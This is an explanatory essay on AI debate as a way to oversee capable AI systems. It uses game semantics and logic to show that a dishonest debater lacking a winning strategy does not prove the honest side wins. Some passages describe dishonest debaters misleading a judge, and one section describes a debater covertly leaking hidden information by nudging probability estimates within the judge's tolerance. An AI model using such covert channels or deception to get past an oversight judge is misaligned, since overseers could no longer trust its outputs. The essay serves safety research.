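# AI debate as oversight: does the lack of a winning dishonest strategy show honesty?

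## The debate game and the question it raises

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, who decides which debater wins. The idea is that a debater who lies should lose, because an equally able opponent can show the judge where the lie is. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since studied it with proofs, human volunteers and language models. Much of that work asks whether a dishonest debater can win. A further question is what it would show about honesty if none could, and answering it requires some care with terms.

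Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding good outputs, which works only if someone or something can tell which outputs are good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer can do this for some tasks, by comparing a numerical answer with the known one, verifying a formal proof or running tests on code. Its example of a task without such a check is a research project in quantitative social science. An AI system carrying out the project makes many small choices, several of them defensible, under requirements that nobody wrote down. For instance, it should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to catch this by reading the finished paper. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the similar case of a long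 report on public policy, in which a reader who does not understand the science cannot give feedback that makes the report more accurate.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines as the task of reliably supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. The problem remains unsolved. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, first author on the 2018 paper, said that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale.

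A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one, so human judgement is enough to train a robot to do it. On harder tasks, the person may miss a subtle flaw in the output, which a second AI system could point out. But that criticism may also contain a flaw that needs pointing out, and so on. Irving and colleagues saw debate as the natural limit of this process, with each side attacking the other's arguments until the judge has enough information to decide.

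### The rules

The basic game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

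The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debates serve mainly as training. After training, a user can ask a question and read the answers without going through a debate.

Each debater in this game chooses which answer to defend, and both may defend the truth. Many experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer, so that researchers can measure how often that answer wins. In either setting, a debater is honest if it defends the answer it believes is correct, and dishonest if it defends one it believes is wrong. The reward, however, depends only on the verdict. Irving and Amanda Askell state in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the debaters train only to win and have no motive to tell the truth apart from the human's judgement.

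### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues explained the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would give Bob the win. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins.

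This exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice. Alice could have said that Bali is too hot, that the flight takes longer or that the traveller hates jet lag. Bob would have had a reply to each, and Alice perhaps a further reply. In one such exchange that Irving and Askell followed, Alice says Bali is too hot, Bob says the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. All these possible exchanges form a tree, and the real reason Bali is the better answer is the whole tree, which no judge could read. But Alice wanted to win, so if she is good at the game, the objection she actually made was the one most likely to succeed. It failed, which is evidence that the others would have failed too.

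For the judge to rely on the single path, the rules have to be stricter than those of ordinary conversation. If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original claim. The debate ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure, since the judge could have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

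The inference also depends on the players' skill. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can infer that the winner is probably the better player. If Alice had overlooked a decisive objection to Bali, the transcript would look the same, and the judge would have picked the wrong holiday.

### Why training might favour honesty

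The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose this is true and a developer trains a model by having it debate copies of itself. When one copy lies, the other usually shows the judge the flaw and the liar loses, so training makes that kind of lie less likely. When a copy tells the truth, its opponent has to invent a flaw, which is also a lie that is easy to refute. Over many debates, the honest copies earn more reward. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would settle at a point where both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details that the other missed.

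Opposed rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other's lies, even when the developer has no definition of honesty to check them against. A developer might prefer to reward both debaters whenever both are honest, but that would require such a definition in advance, and none exists. Without one, two debaters who shared a reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

Irving and colleagues thought the central claim had to be tested empirically in each setting, and they listed ways the argument could fail even if the claim held. Real systems will play only approximately well, and the hope that nearly optimal play is also nearly honest was "far from a solid argument." Training might also go in circles. Once both debaters are honest, they might lose the habit of catching lies because there are none to catch, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. A much stronger debater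 might also tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* adds the objection that a liar can win by being more convincing than the truth-teller. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving described liars who win by default because neither side can find the flaw in a long argument.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. The criticism is fair for debates in ordinary language between trained models, but less fair for the idealised version, for which the 2018 paper proves a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power.

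### What "cannot win" can mean

In game theory, a strategy is a set of rules for what a player does in every situation the game can reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* defines a winning strategy as one with which the player always wins, whatever the opponent does. At most one player can have a winning strategy, because if both had one and used it, both would win. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

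A small invented game shows how these fit together. The question is whether a company made a profit last year. It made a loss, and the dishonest debater defends "profit." The dishonest debater moves first, arguing either that sales were high or that costs were low. The honest debater replies by opening one of two pages of the accounts, so the game tree has four ends. The judge has time to read only that page. The page on refunds refutes the argument from sales, and the page on unpaid bills refutes the argument from costs. If the honest debater opens the wrong page, the judge sees no flaw in the argument and sides with the dishonest debater.

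| Dishonest debater's argument | Honest debater opens the refunds page | Honest debater opens the unpaid bills page |
|---|---|---|
| Sales were high | Honest debater wins | Dishonest debater wins |
| Costs were low | Dishonest debater wins | Honest debater wins |

The dishonest debater has no winning strategy, because each argument loses to one of the pages. The honest debater's winning strategy is to open the refunds page after the argument from sales and the unpaid bills page after the argument from costs. This strategy forms an equilibrium with either dishonest argument, because the dishonest debater would still lose after switching. An honest debater that always opens the refunds page also beats the argument from sales, but these two strategies are not an equilibrium, because the dishonest debater would gain by switching to the argument from costs.

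The honest debater needs to hear the argument before it chooses the page, because each lie has a page that refutes it but no single page refutes both. Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two sets of debate rules. Under the rules they designed, an honest strategy wins with overwhelming probability whatever a lying opponent does. Under an earlier set, every dishonest strategy can be beaten by some reply, but the reply depends on the particular lie, possibly in a complicated way. They consider the first guarantee, which is stronger, much easier to train for.

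Language models choose their words partly at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) therefore defines a strategy as a probability distribution over the messages a debater could send at each point, given the question and what the debater has seen so far. A strategy counts as winning if it wins with a high enough probability.

"The dishonest debater cannot win" can mean three different things. One is that the dishonest side has no winning strategy. This is a claim about the whole game tree, and it is true of the game about the accounts, even though the dishonest debater wins that game whenever the honest debater opens the wrong page.

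The claim that there is no winning dishonest strategy may also mean that somebody searched for one and found none. If the game had a third argument, from gains on exchange rates, which neither page refutes, the dishonest debater would have a winning strategy. A research team that tried only the arguments from sales and costs would accurately report that it had found no such strategy. Irving and Askell faced this problem when they planned experiments with human debaters. Liars picked at random might lose only because they lacked practice. Researchers can let the debaters practise against each other and keep those who win most often, but they will still be somewhat uncertain whether a better strategy exists.

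Or the result may mean only that this dishonest debater lost this debate. The dishonest debater argued from sales, and the honest debater won by opening the refunds page, but that is only one path through the game tree. The transcript would be identical if the honest debater had opened the refunds page out of habit and would have lost to the argument from costs.

A person can check all four endings of a small game by hand, but not every ending of a debate in ordinary language, where each statement may be any sentence. Claims that no winning dishonest strategy exists therefore come from proofs about simplified games. Experiments instead report debates that the dishonest side lost and searches that failed to find a winning strategy.

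### Correct answers, honest debaters and honest systems

The word "honesty" also needs a definition, separate from correctness, which is a property of answers. A debater is honest in a particular debate if it defends what it believes. An AI system "believes" the answer it would rely on if it needed the fact for a task of its own. A system is disposed to honesty if it tells the truth across situations, including when no judge is watching.

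A correct answer, an honest debater and an honest system are three different things. Suppose a bridge cannot carry a 40-tonne lorry, and a debater is asked whether it can. The debater has misread the engineering tables and believes the bridge will hold, but it argues "no" because it expects the judge to prefer caution. Its answer is correct, but it is debating dishonestly. Had it argued "yes," it would have been an honest debater with a wrong answer, and it might well be an honest system that made a mistake. Another debater has read the tables properly and argues "no," but only because it expects its opponent to show them to the judge. When a haulier in a hurry asks it the same question with no opponent present, it says the bridge will hold. It debated honestly and gave a correct answer, but it is not an honest system. A system disposed to honesty can also be a dishonest debater, if an experimenter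 assigns it the wrong side.

Writers on debate sometimes differ in which of these they mean by honesty. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case for debate, a structured argument that a system trained this way is safe to use. The sketch defines honesty as outputting correct answers. This definition makes honesty easier to measure, but it also counts the cautious debater at the bridge as honest. The sketch argues separately that the error rate will stay low once the system is in use, rather than assuming that good behaviour in training will last. For that reason, it proposes continuing the debate training during use.

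Holland and colleagues go further and ask what a debater can do while answering correctly and making accurate statements. Usually many different arguments would win, and the debater may choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. In the version of debate they analyse, one debater reports a long series of probability estimates, and the judge rejects a disputed estimate only if it is off by more than a set margin. Within that margin, the debater can nudge each estimate up or down according to a hidden fact unrelated to the question. They show mathematically that, although each nudge reveals very little, the total information passed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the debater keeps an acceptable chance of winning.

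## Negation as an exchange of roles, and games that neither side can win

In the game about the company's accounts, the dishonest debater has no winning strategy and the honest debater has one. The first fact doesn't imply the second, because in some games neither player has a winning strategy. Logicians have worked out when this happens, because some of them define truth through a game and treat the word "not" as an exchange of roles between the players.

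### Truth as a game

Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish philosopher and logician, set out the basic framework in 1968. Each game needs a sentence and a structure, which is a fixed collection of objects together with the facts about them. One player, the verifier, tries to reach a true statement about particular objects. The other, the falsifier, tries to reach a false one. The form of the sentence determines who moves:

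| Form of the sentence | What happens |
|---|---|
| A or B | The verifier chooses A or B, and play continues with that part |
| A and B | The falsifier chooses A or B, and play continues with that part |
| There is an x such that... | The verifier picks an object for x |
| For every x... | The falsifier picks an object for x |
| Not A | The players swap roles and play A |
| A simple statement, such as "3 is even" | The game ends, and the verifier wins if the statement is true |

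The verifier picks the object for "there is" because one good example makes such a sentence true. When a sentence is about every object, the falsifier picks, since the sentence must hold even in the worst case.

A sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy and false if the falsifier has one. Winning a single play does not show that the sentence is true or false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) points out. Suppose the structure contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the sentence is "for every x, either x is even or there is a y larger than x." Alice is the verifier and Bob is the falsifier. If Bob picks 1, Alice can choose the second half of the sentence, pick 2 as the larger number and win. But Bob made a mistake, because if he had picked 3, Alice would have lost whether she claimed that 3 is even or looked for a larger number.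 Picking 3 is a winning strategy for Bob, so the sentence is false. If the structure also contained 4, the sentence would be true, because Alice could answer 4 by saying it is even and any smaller number by naming 4.

If we put "not" in front of the sentence and go back to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, Alice again starts as the verifier, but the game begins with a swap that gives her the falsifier's role in the original game. She picks 3 and wins. Under this rule, called role-exchange negation, the verifier can win "not A" exactly when the falsifier can win A.

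The standard definition of truth in logic, which Alfred Tarski proposed in the early 1930s, does not involve players. Under that definition, "not A" is true whenever A is not true, which is called contradictory negation. Tarski's definition and the game definition agree for first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and," "or," "not," "every" and "some." (The proof uses the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree about negation because in every first-order game, one of the two players has a winning strategy.

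### Why one player can always win

In a two-player game with a maximum length and no draws, where the players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move (perfect information), one player can always force a win. We can find out which player by working backwards from the endings. First we label each ending with the name of its winner. We then label each position one move before the end with the name of the player whose turn it is if they can move to an ending with their own name, and with their opponent's name otherwise. We repeat this one move further back each time until the opening position has a name. The player with that name can win by always moving to a position that has the same name.

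This method is backward induction. Ernst Zermelo knew by 1913 that every such game is determined, meaning that one player has a winning strategy. In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart extended the result to games with no maximum length, provided that somebody always wins after finitely many moves.

In the game about the accounts, the honest debater can win after either argument by opening the right page, so both of those positions carry its name. The dishonest debater moves first but can only move to one of them, so the opening position carries the honest debater's name as well. The same reasoning works as a step in logic. Compare two statements:

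- No dishonest argument beats every reply.
- Every dishonest argument has a reply that beats it.

If each ending has exactly one winner, saying that the dishonest debater has no winning strategy means the same as saying that the honest debater has one. The honest debater's strategy is to wait for the argument and then give the reply that beats it. In a longer game, the same reasoning applies at every move.

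Determinacy also explains the law of excluded middle, which holds that "A or not A" is always true. The verifier chooses which half to defend. If the verifier has a winning strategy for A, they choose A. Otherwise, by determinacy, the falsifier has one, so the verifier chooses "not A," which swaps the roles, and uses the falsifier's strategy.

### A two-move game that neither player can win

Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced independence-friendly logic in 1989. It extends first-order logic with a notation for choices that a player makes without seeing some of the earlier ones. One of its simplest sentences is "for every x there is a y, chosen without seeing x, such that x = y." This is written ∀x (∃y/∀x) x = y, where the slash means "independent of."

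In a structure with two objects, *a* and *b*, the falsifier picks one, and the verifier has to pick the same one without knowing which it was. The verifier has no winning strategy, because picking *a* loses when the falsifier picks *b*, and vice versa. The falsifier has none either, because the verifier may happen to match whichever object it picks. The game is therefore not determined, even though it lasts only two moves and always produces a winner.

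Backward induction fails here at the verifier's move. The verifier could win from the position after *a* by picking *a*, and from the position after *b* by picking *b*. But it cannot tell the two positions apart, so it cannot combine these moves into one strategy.

The game about the accounts becomes this game if the honest debater must choose a page before hearing the argument. The table of outcomes stays the same, but no single page refutes both lies, so the honest debater no longer has a winning strategy. The dishonest debater has none under either set of rules.

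The sentence about matching objects is therefore not true in the two-object structure. Its role-exchange negation is not true either, because the falsifier has no winning strategy. Excluded middle fails because a verifier who has to choose between A and "not A" has no winning strategy for either one. This result follows from Hintikka's definitions of truth and falsity, without an added third truth value, once some games have no winning strategy for either side.

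The record of one play, like the transcript of one debate, cannot show whether the verifier chose independently of the falsifier, because a verifier that matched the falsifier's choice may have seen it or guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that independence between moves is meaningful only for a strategy that covers many possible plays, not for a single play.

### How often each side wins

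Neither player can be certain of winning, but each can guarantee some chance of winning by choosing at random. Suppose the verifier picks *a* with probability p. It wins with probability p if the falsifier picks *a*, and with probability 1 − p if the falsifier picks *b*. The smaller of these probabilities is largest when p is 1/2, so the verifier can guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning. The falsifier can prevent the verifier from doing better by also picking each option with probability 1/2.

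With n objects, the same reasoning gives the verifier a 1/n chance of winning. In *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications*, Sevenster (2014) treats this number as the value of the sentence. On finite structures, the value is 1 exactly when the sentence is true and 0 exactly when it is false. Sevenster writes that nobody has yet given the values in between a coherent interpretation as a kind of truth.

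The value is easy to interpret, however, as a measure of how often each side wins, and it shows how weak "no winning strategy" can be. With 100 objects, the falsifier has no winning strategy but still wins 99% of the time. A dishonest debater might have 100 possible arguments about the accounts, each refuted by a different page, while the honest debater has to choose its page in advance. The dishonest debater could not be certain of winning, but it would win 99 debates out of 100.

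John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a guarantee even when neither side has a winning strategy. It implies that in every finite zero-sum game, the best chances of winning that the two players can each secure add up to 1. If the dishonest debater cannot secure more than a 30% chance of winning, the honest debater can secure at least 70%. If we know only that the dishonest debater has no winning strategy, we can conclude only that the honest debater can secure a chance above zero.

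### Two kinds of "not"

Independence-friendly logic needs two negation symbols because role-exchange negation and contradictory negation are no longer equivalent. The contradictory negation of the sentence about matching objects means that the verifier has no winning strategy, which is true exactly when the structure has at least two objects. The sentence's role-exchange negation means that some object differs from every object, including itself, which is false in every structure.

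Contradictory negation is also the only part of the logic with no rule of play. The verifier chooses at an "or", and the players swap roles at a role-exchange negation. A contradictory negation is a claim about the whole game, made from outside it, that a certain kind of strategy does not exist. It preserves excluded middle, but a player who learns that a contradictory negation is true learns nothing about how to play.

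Even if we know exactly when the verifier can win, we learn almost nothing about when the falsifier can, except that the two cases never overlap. Burgess (2003) proved this in *A Remark on Henkin Sentences and Their Contraries* for Henkin sentences, an older notation for the same kind of restricted choice, setting aside structures with only one object. For any two such sentences that are never true together, Burgess showed how to build a third that is true exactly when the first is, and whose role-exchange negation is true exactly when the second is.

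The main trick in the proof is to take a game in which the falsifier has a winning strategy and let the verifier choose, at the start, to play the matching game instead. Neither player can be sure of winning the matching game, so the verifier still has no winning strategy and the falsifier no longer has one.

A dishonest debater could do something similar. Suppose it is allowed to change the subject from the accounts to a question where the honest debater must guess which of two sealed files contains the refutation. The dishonest debater still has no winning strategy, so the list of arguments that guarantee it a win remains empty. But the honest debater can no longer be sure of winning.

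Logicians disagree about what follows for the meaning of "not." The proof that justified role exchange in first-order logic depended on determinacy, so it does not carry over to independence-friendly logic. Hintikka responded that role exchange had always been the correct intuitive meaning and needed no justification. Burgess thought the debate over Hintikka's philosophical claims had given too little attention to how badly this kind of negation behaves. Two sentences can be true in exactly the same structures while their role-exchange negations are true in different ones. For debate, it is enough to state which kind of negation a claim uses.

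### Linear logic and the copy-cat strategy

Role exchange also appears in linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s and in which a proof uses each hypothesis exactly once. In *Resource modalities in game semantics*, Melliès and Tabareau (2007) describe an interpretation, which they credit to Andreas Blass, in which formulas correspond to games and proofs to strategies. Negating a game exchanges the players' roles, so negating it twice returns the original game. Melliès and Tabareau then replace this exchange with a weaker negation, under which a game and its double negation can differ.

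Linear logic has more than one "or," and the difference matters for excluded middle. In one, the player chooses one of two games at the start and abandons the other, as in Hintikka's rule. In another, both games stay open, and the player can switch between them and needs to win only one.

*Information, Processes and Games* (2016) illustrates the second version with a method for beating a chess grandmaster. An amateur plays Garry Kasparov on two boards, taking Black on one and White on the other. The amateur waits for Kasparov's opening move as White and copies it on the second board. When Kasparov replies there as Black, the amateur copies the reply to the first board, and so on. If Kasparov wins on one board, he loses on the other, so the amateur wins a game without knowing anything about chess. Two players reportedly tried this against Alexander Alekhine in the 1920s, but the symmetry between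 the boards broke down and Alekhine won both games easily.

The copy-cat player can therefore always win "A or not A" in this second sense, even if neither player has a winning strategy for A. But the win gives no information about A, just as the amateur who beats Kasparov on one board doesn't learn whether White or Black has the better position. Likewise, a debater who argued both sides of a question against the same opponent could copy the opponent's arguments from one debate to the other. If the judge treated both sides alike, the debater would be sure to win one of the debates, but the result wouldn't help anyone learn the answer.

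### "The liar cannot win" under different debate rules

The claim "the dishonest debater has a winning strategy" can be negated in two ways. Contradictory negation gives "the dishonest debater has no winning strategy", and role-exchange negation gives "the honest debater has a winning strategy". The second negation always implies the first, since two players cannot both have winning strategies, but the first implies the second only if the game is determined, meaning that one of the players has a winning strategy. Someone who wants to rely on debate needs the second, because a dishonest debater without a winning strategy may still win most of the time.

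The basic rules of the 2018 proposal largely satisfy the conditions for determinacy. The debaters take turns making a limited number of statements, and the judge has to pick a winner. If the judge would always give the same verdict on the same transcript, and both debaters know everything relevant to that verdict, one of them has a winning strategy.

The debater with a winning strategy need not be the honest one. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Suppose both debaters saw it land but cannot prove what they saw. The judge knows only what the debaters say, so the possible transcripts and verdicts are the same for heads as for tails. A strategy that wins for the debater arguing for heads when the coin shows heads also wins when it shows tails. Because the game is determined, one of the debaters has a winning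 strategy, and that debater can win even when the coin landed the other way. Showing that the honest debater can win therefore requires a separate argument about the judge and the evidence.

**Hidden information.** If a debater does not know something that its best reply depends on, the game may stop being determined, as it did when the honest debater had to choose a page in advance. But hiding a fact late in a debate achieves little if the debater could record it earlier. In one variant of the matching game, the verifier sees the falsifier's choice, makes an extra choice of its own, and then has to match the falsifier's choice without looking back at it. The verifier can win by copying the falsifier's choice in its extra move and then repeating that move.

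Debaters also cannot see each other's reasoning. Irving and colleagues point out that when players have limited computing power, this makes even an open game somewhat like a game with hidden information. Real players cannot use every strategy that exists in theory, and *Changing a semantics* (2014) notes that ruling out some strategies can make a determined game undetermined. As one remedy for hidden reasoning, Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it computes. They expect this to make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

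**Simultaneous moves.** Speaking first or second may give a debater an unfair advantage, so Irving and colleagues consider having both debaters speak at the same time, each seeing only the statements from earlier rounds. This removes the advantage but creates the same problem as hidden information. If the dishonest debater presents its argument about the accounts while the honest debater opens a page, each has to guess what the other will do. A second round solves this if the honest debater may open the other page and the dishonest debater may not introduce a new argument. If the dishonest debater may introduce one, both have to guess again in the last round.

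Backward induction still works in a game with draws, but it has three possible results: one player can force a win, the other can, or each can force at least a draw. So if the dishonest debater has no winning strategy, the honest debater may have one or may only be able to force a draw. In an extreme case, the game could be a draw whenever the judge sees no flaw in an argument, and a win for the honest debater otherwise. The dishonest debater could never win this game, even if its opponent stayed silent. The designers can rule out draws by choosing a default winner for when nobody demonstrates a flaw. This makes the game determined again, but the choice of default may decide who has the winning strategy.

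A human judge may give different verdicts on the same debate. Suppose the judge misreads the page of accounts four times in ten and then sides with the wrong debater. If the honest debater hears the argument first, its best play wins 60% of the time, and neither debater can be certain of winning. Holland and colleagues count a strategy as winning if its chance of winning is high enough, so whether a debater has a winning strategy depends on the threshold. With a threshold of two-thirds, neither debater has one here, but the honest debater would if the judge made this mistake only one time in ten. Reporting the best chance of winning that each side can guarantee avoids the problem, because the two chances always add up to 1.

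A random judge also affects how a losing debater behaves. Irving and colleagues compare such a debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. The debater might look for a subtle argument that could turn out to be important, or mislead the judge and hope for a lucky verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could award a score between −1 and 1 instead of just declaring a winner, so that such gambles would leave the debater worse off on average.

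### When a debate is too short to settle the question

Some questions have answers that the debaters cannot establish in the moves they have. If the judge still has to pick an answer, it may be wrong, and nobody could tell. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can successfully argue that the ignorance is justified.

Two small game trees with a number at each ending illustrate this. One player, "max," wants to reach a high number, and the other, "min," wants a low one. Max moves first, and the value V of a tree is the number they reach if both play perfectly. The debate is about whether V is at most 4. Some paths through the trees are three moves long, but the debaters may play only two.

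One tree has long paths, but they do not affect V. Min can always force a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so V is at most 4. If max claimed that the question was too deep to settle, min could refute the claim by playing those moves.

In the other tree, V is 5, so the correct answer is no. Max starts by moving towards a long path. Min can leave that path only by ending the game at 10, which does not show that V is at most 4. If min stays on the path, the two moves run out before the debaters reach a number, at a position where max would move next. So min cannot prove in two moves that V is at most 4, but max cannot prove that V is more than 4 either, because min can keep play on the long path.

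With three moves, the second game is determined and max can show that V is more than 4. With two moves, min cannot prove that V is at most 4, but max cannot prove that V is more than 4 either, so neither side can win, as in a game with draws. A judge who treated min's failure as proof that V is more than 4 would be right here, but only by luck. If the long path had led to a 3 instead of a 5, min would still have failed within two moves, and V might well have been at most 4.

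Irving and colleagues give a larger example, in which the debaters have 100 moves to settle who can win a board game of variable length. Alice says the game will take more than 100 moves. They then play it, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay her defeat. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If he does not, and both played perfectly, Alice was right that the result depends on longer games.

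This works because the dispute about ignorance is itself a determined game. Bob either wins by move 100 or he does not, so there are no draws, and both players see every move. If Bob has no strategy for winning in time, Alice must have one for delaying him. She can therefore demonstrate by her own play that Bob lacks a winning strategy, a claim that normally only somebody looking at the whole game tree could check. She has to show that Bob cannot avoid long games without giving up his win. The mere existence of long games would not prove this. Mathematicians have constructed artificial games of Go with more than 10^47 moves, although professional games rarely last more than 400.

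In ordinary language, the rules for claiming ignorance are less exact. In the debate about holidays, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To rebut her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, even one the judge considers impossible to compare with it. How hard this is depends on how readily the judge accepts claims of ignorance. If the judge accepts them too easily, debate becomes useless, because the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Researchers would notice this, since the debaters would plead ignorance all the time. They might not notice the opposite problem, in which a debater confidently answers an unsettled question and its opponent cannot persuade the judge that the question is unsettled.

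## Failure to prove and proof of the opposite

Hintikka's games take place in a fixed structure, where every simple statement is already true or false. A judge in a debate usually cannot look up such facts and can only see whether an argument succeeds. In games about proof, failing to establish an answer often does not show that the opposite answer is correct, though a judge may be tempted to conclude this when a debater fails. Programmers routinely draw the same conclusion in databases, but they need an extra assumption to justify it.

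### A game that tests for validity

In 1958 the German philosopher and mathematician Paul Lorenzen proposed a game for testing whether a statement is valid, meaning that it holds whatever the facts are. His student Kuno Lorenz developed it further. One player, the proponent, states a thesis, and the other, the opponent, attacks it. The players then take turns, and each move either attacks something the other player has stated or answers an attack. A player who has no move left loses.

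The form of a statement determines how a player can attack and defend it:

| Statement | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A or ask for B | State the half that the attacker asked for |
| A or B | Ask which one | State A or state B |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None |
| For every x... | Name an object | Make the statement about that object |
| There is an x such that... | Ask for an example | Name an object and make the statement about it |

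Both players follow this table, but the proponent must also follow the Formal Rule, which lets the proponent make a simple statement, such as "it is raining," only if the opponent has already made it. Nobody checks simple statements against the facts, so the proponent has to build a defence from what the opponent has granted.

Suppose the thesis is "if p and q, then p," where p and q stand for any simple statements. The opponent attacks by stating "p and q." The proponent cannot answer with p yet, so the proponent asks for the first half of "p and q." The opponent must state p, the proponent repeats it, and the opponent has no move left.

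The opponent had no better move at any point, so the proponent has a winning strategy, which makes the thesis valid. As in Hintikka's games, winning a single play is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), the proponent can win with the invalid thesis "p and (if p, then p)" if the opponent mistakenly asks for the second half.

### The right to change an answer

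Classical logic treats every statement as true or false, even if nobody can tell which. Intuitionistic logic explains statements through proofs instead, and a proof of "A or B" has to contain a proof of A or a proof of B. It therefore rejects "p or not p" as a general law. The game for "p or not p" begins in the same way for both logics:

1. The proponent states "p or not p."
2. The opponent asks which half the proponent will defend.
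3. The proponent cannot state p, because the opponent has not stated it, and so answers "not p."
4. The opponent attacks "not p" by stating p.

Under the intuitionistic rules, the proponent has now lost, because the table gives no defence for "not p" and no way to attack a simple statement. The proponent can't go back to the question in step 2 and answer p, which the opponent has just stated, because the rules allow only one answer to each attack. The classical rules allow a second answer, so the proponent states p and wins.

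Both versions use the same table, so "and," "or" and "not" keep their rules of attack and defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* distinguishes two permissions that the classical rules add. The proponent may answer the same attack again, which is needed to defend "p or not p," and may answer an old attack while a newer one is still open, which is needed to defend "if not not p, then p." With both permissions, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis is provable in classical logic. Walter Felscher proved in 1985 that without them, the same holds for intuitionistic logic.

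A player can therefore lose because of a rule about revising answers. The 2018 debate rules contain a similar restriction, under which Alice loses if she drops Alaska halfway through the debate and proposes Hawaii. Her loss shows that she could not defend Alaska, but Hawaii might still be the best place to go.

### What the opponent's win means

If players can repeat themselves only a limited number of times, every play ends and exactly one player has a winning strategy. So whenever the thesis is not valid, the opponent has a winning strategy. This strategy may seem to prove the negation of the thesis, because under role-exchange negation, whoever can defeat A can win "not A."

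Under the rules of the dialogue game, a proof of "not A" is a winning strategy for the proponent in the game that starts with "not A." So if the opponent's winning strategy against A were a proof of "not A," the proponent could always win that second game.

Let A be the statement "not p." The opponent attacks it by stating p and wins. This win does not prove "not not p," because the proponent also loses with "not not p" as the thesis. The opponent attacks that thesis by stating "not p," and the proponent can attack "not p" only by stating p, which the Formal Rule forbids. The opponent wins both games under the classical rules as well as the intuitionistic ones. Exchanging the players is not the same as negating the thesis here, because the Formal Rule restricts only the proponent.

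The intuitionistic game for "p or not p" is an even clearer counterexample. The opponent can beat this thesis, but the proponent can prove that its negation is contradictory, by winning with "not not (p or not p)":

1. The opponent attacks the thesis by stating "not (p or not p)."
2. The proponent attacks that by stating "p or not p."
3. The opponent asks which half, the proponent answers "not p," and the opponent states p.
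4. The proponent cannot change the earlier answer, but can repeat the attack from step 2 by stating "p or not p" again.
5. The opponent asks which half again. This is a new question, so the proponent can answer p, and the opponent has no move left.

The opponent's win shows only that the thesis is not valid. A countermodel, a situation where the thesis is false, shows the same thing. Suppose the thesis is "if the company sold its cars or its lorries, it sold its cars." The opponent attacks by stating that the company sold its cars or its lorries. The proponent asks which, and the opponent answers that it sold its lorries. The proponent has no move left, and the opponent's answer describes a countermodel, a company that sold only its lorries. But the actual company may have sold its cars, in which case the thesis is true of it.

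The intuitionistic countermodel to "p or not p" has two stages of knowledge, and p is proved only at the later one. At the earlier stage, p does not hold yet, and "not p" does not hold either, because p is proved later.

### Countermodels as strategies

An opponent can use a countermodel to defeat any defence of a thesis. For example, an opponent who has in mind the company with only lorries can answer every question by describing that company. Delande, Miller and Saurin (2009), in *Proof and refutation in MALL as a game*, find a similar contest in a standard proof that first-order logic is complete, meaning that it can prove every valid statement. One player tries to complete every branch of a proof, and the other looks for a branch that nobody can complete. Exactly one of them succeeds, and if it is the second player, the unfinished branch describes a countermodel.

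Proofs and countermodels, for a statement and for its negation, give four possibilities that are easy to confuse. In classical logic they combine as follows:

| Statement A | Proof of A | Proof of "not A" | Countermodel to A | Countermodel to "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p or not p | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| p and not p | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| If p or q, then p | No | No | Yes | Yes |

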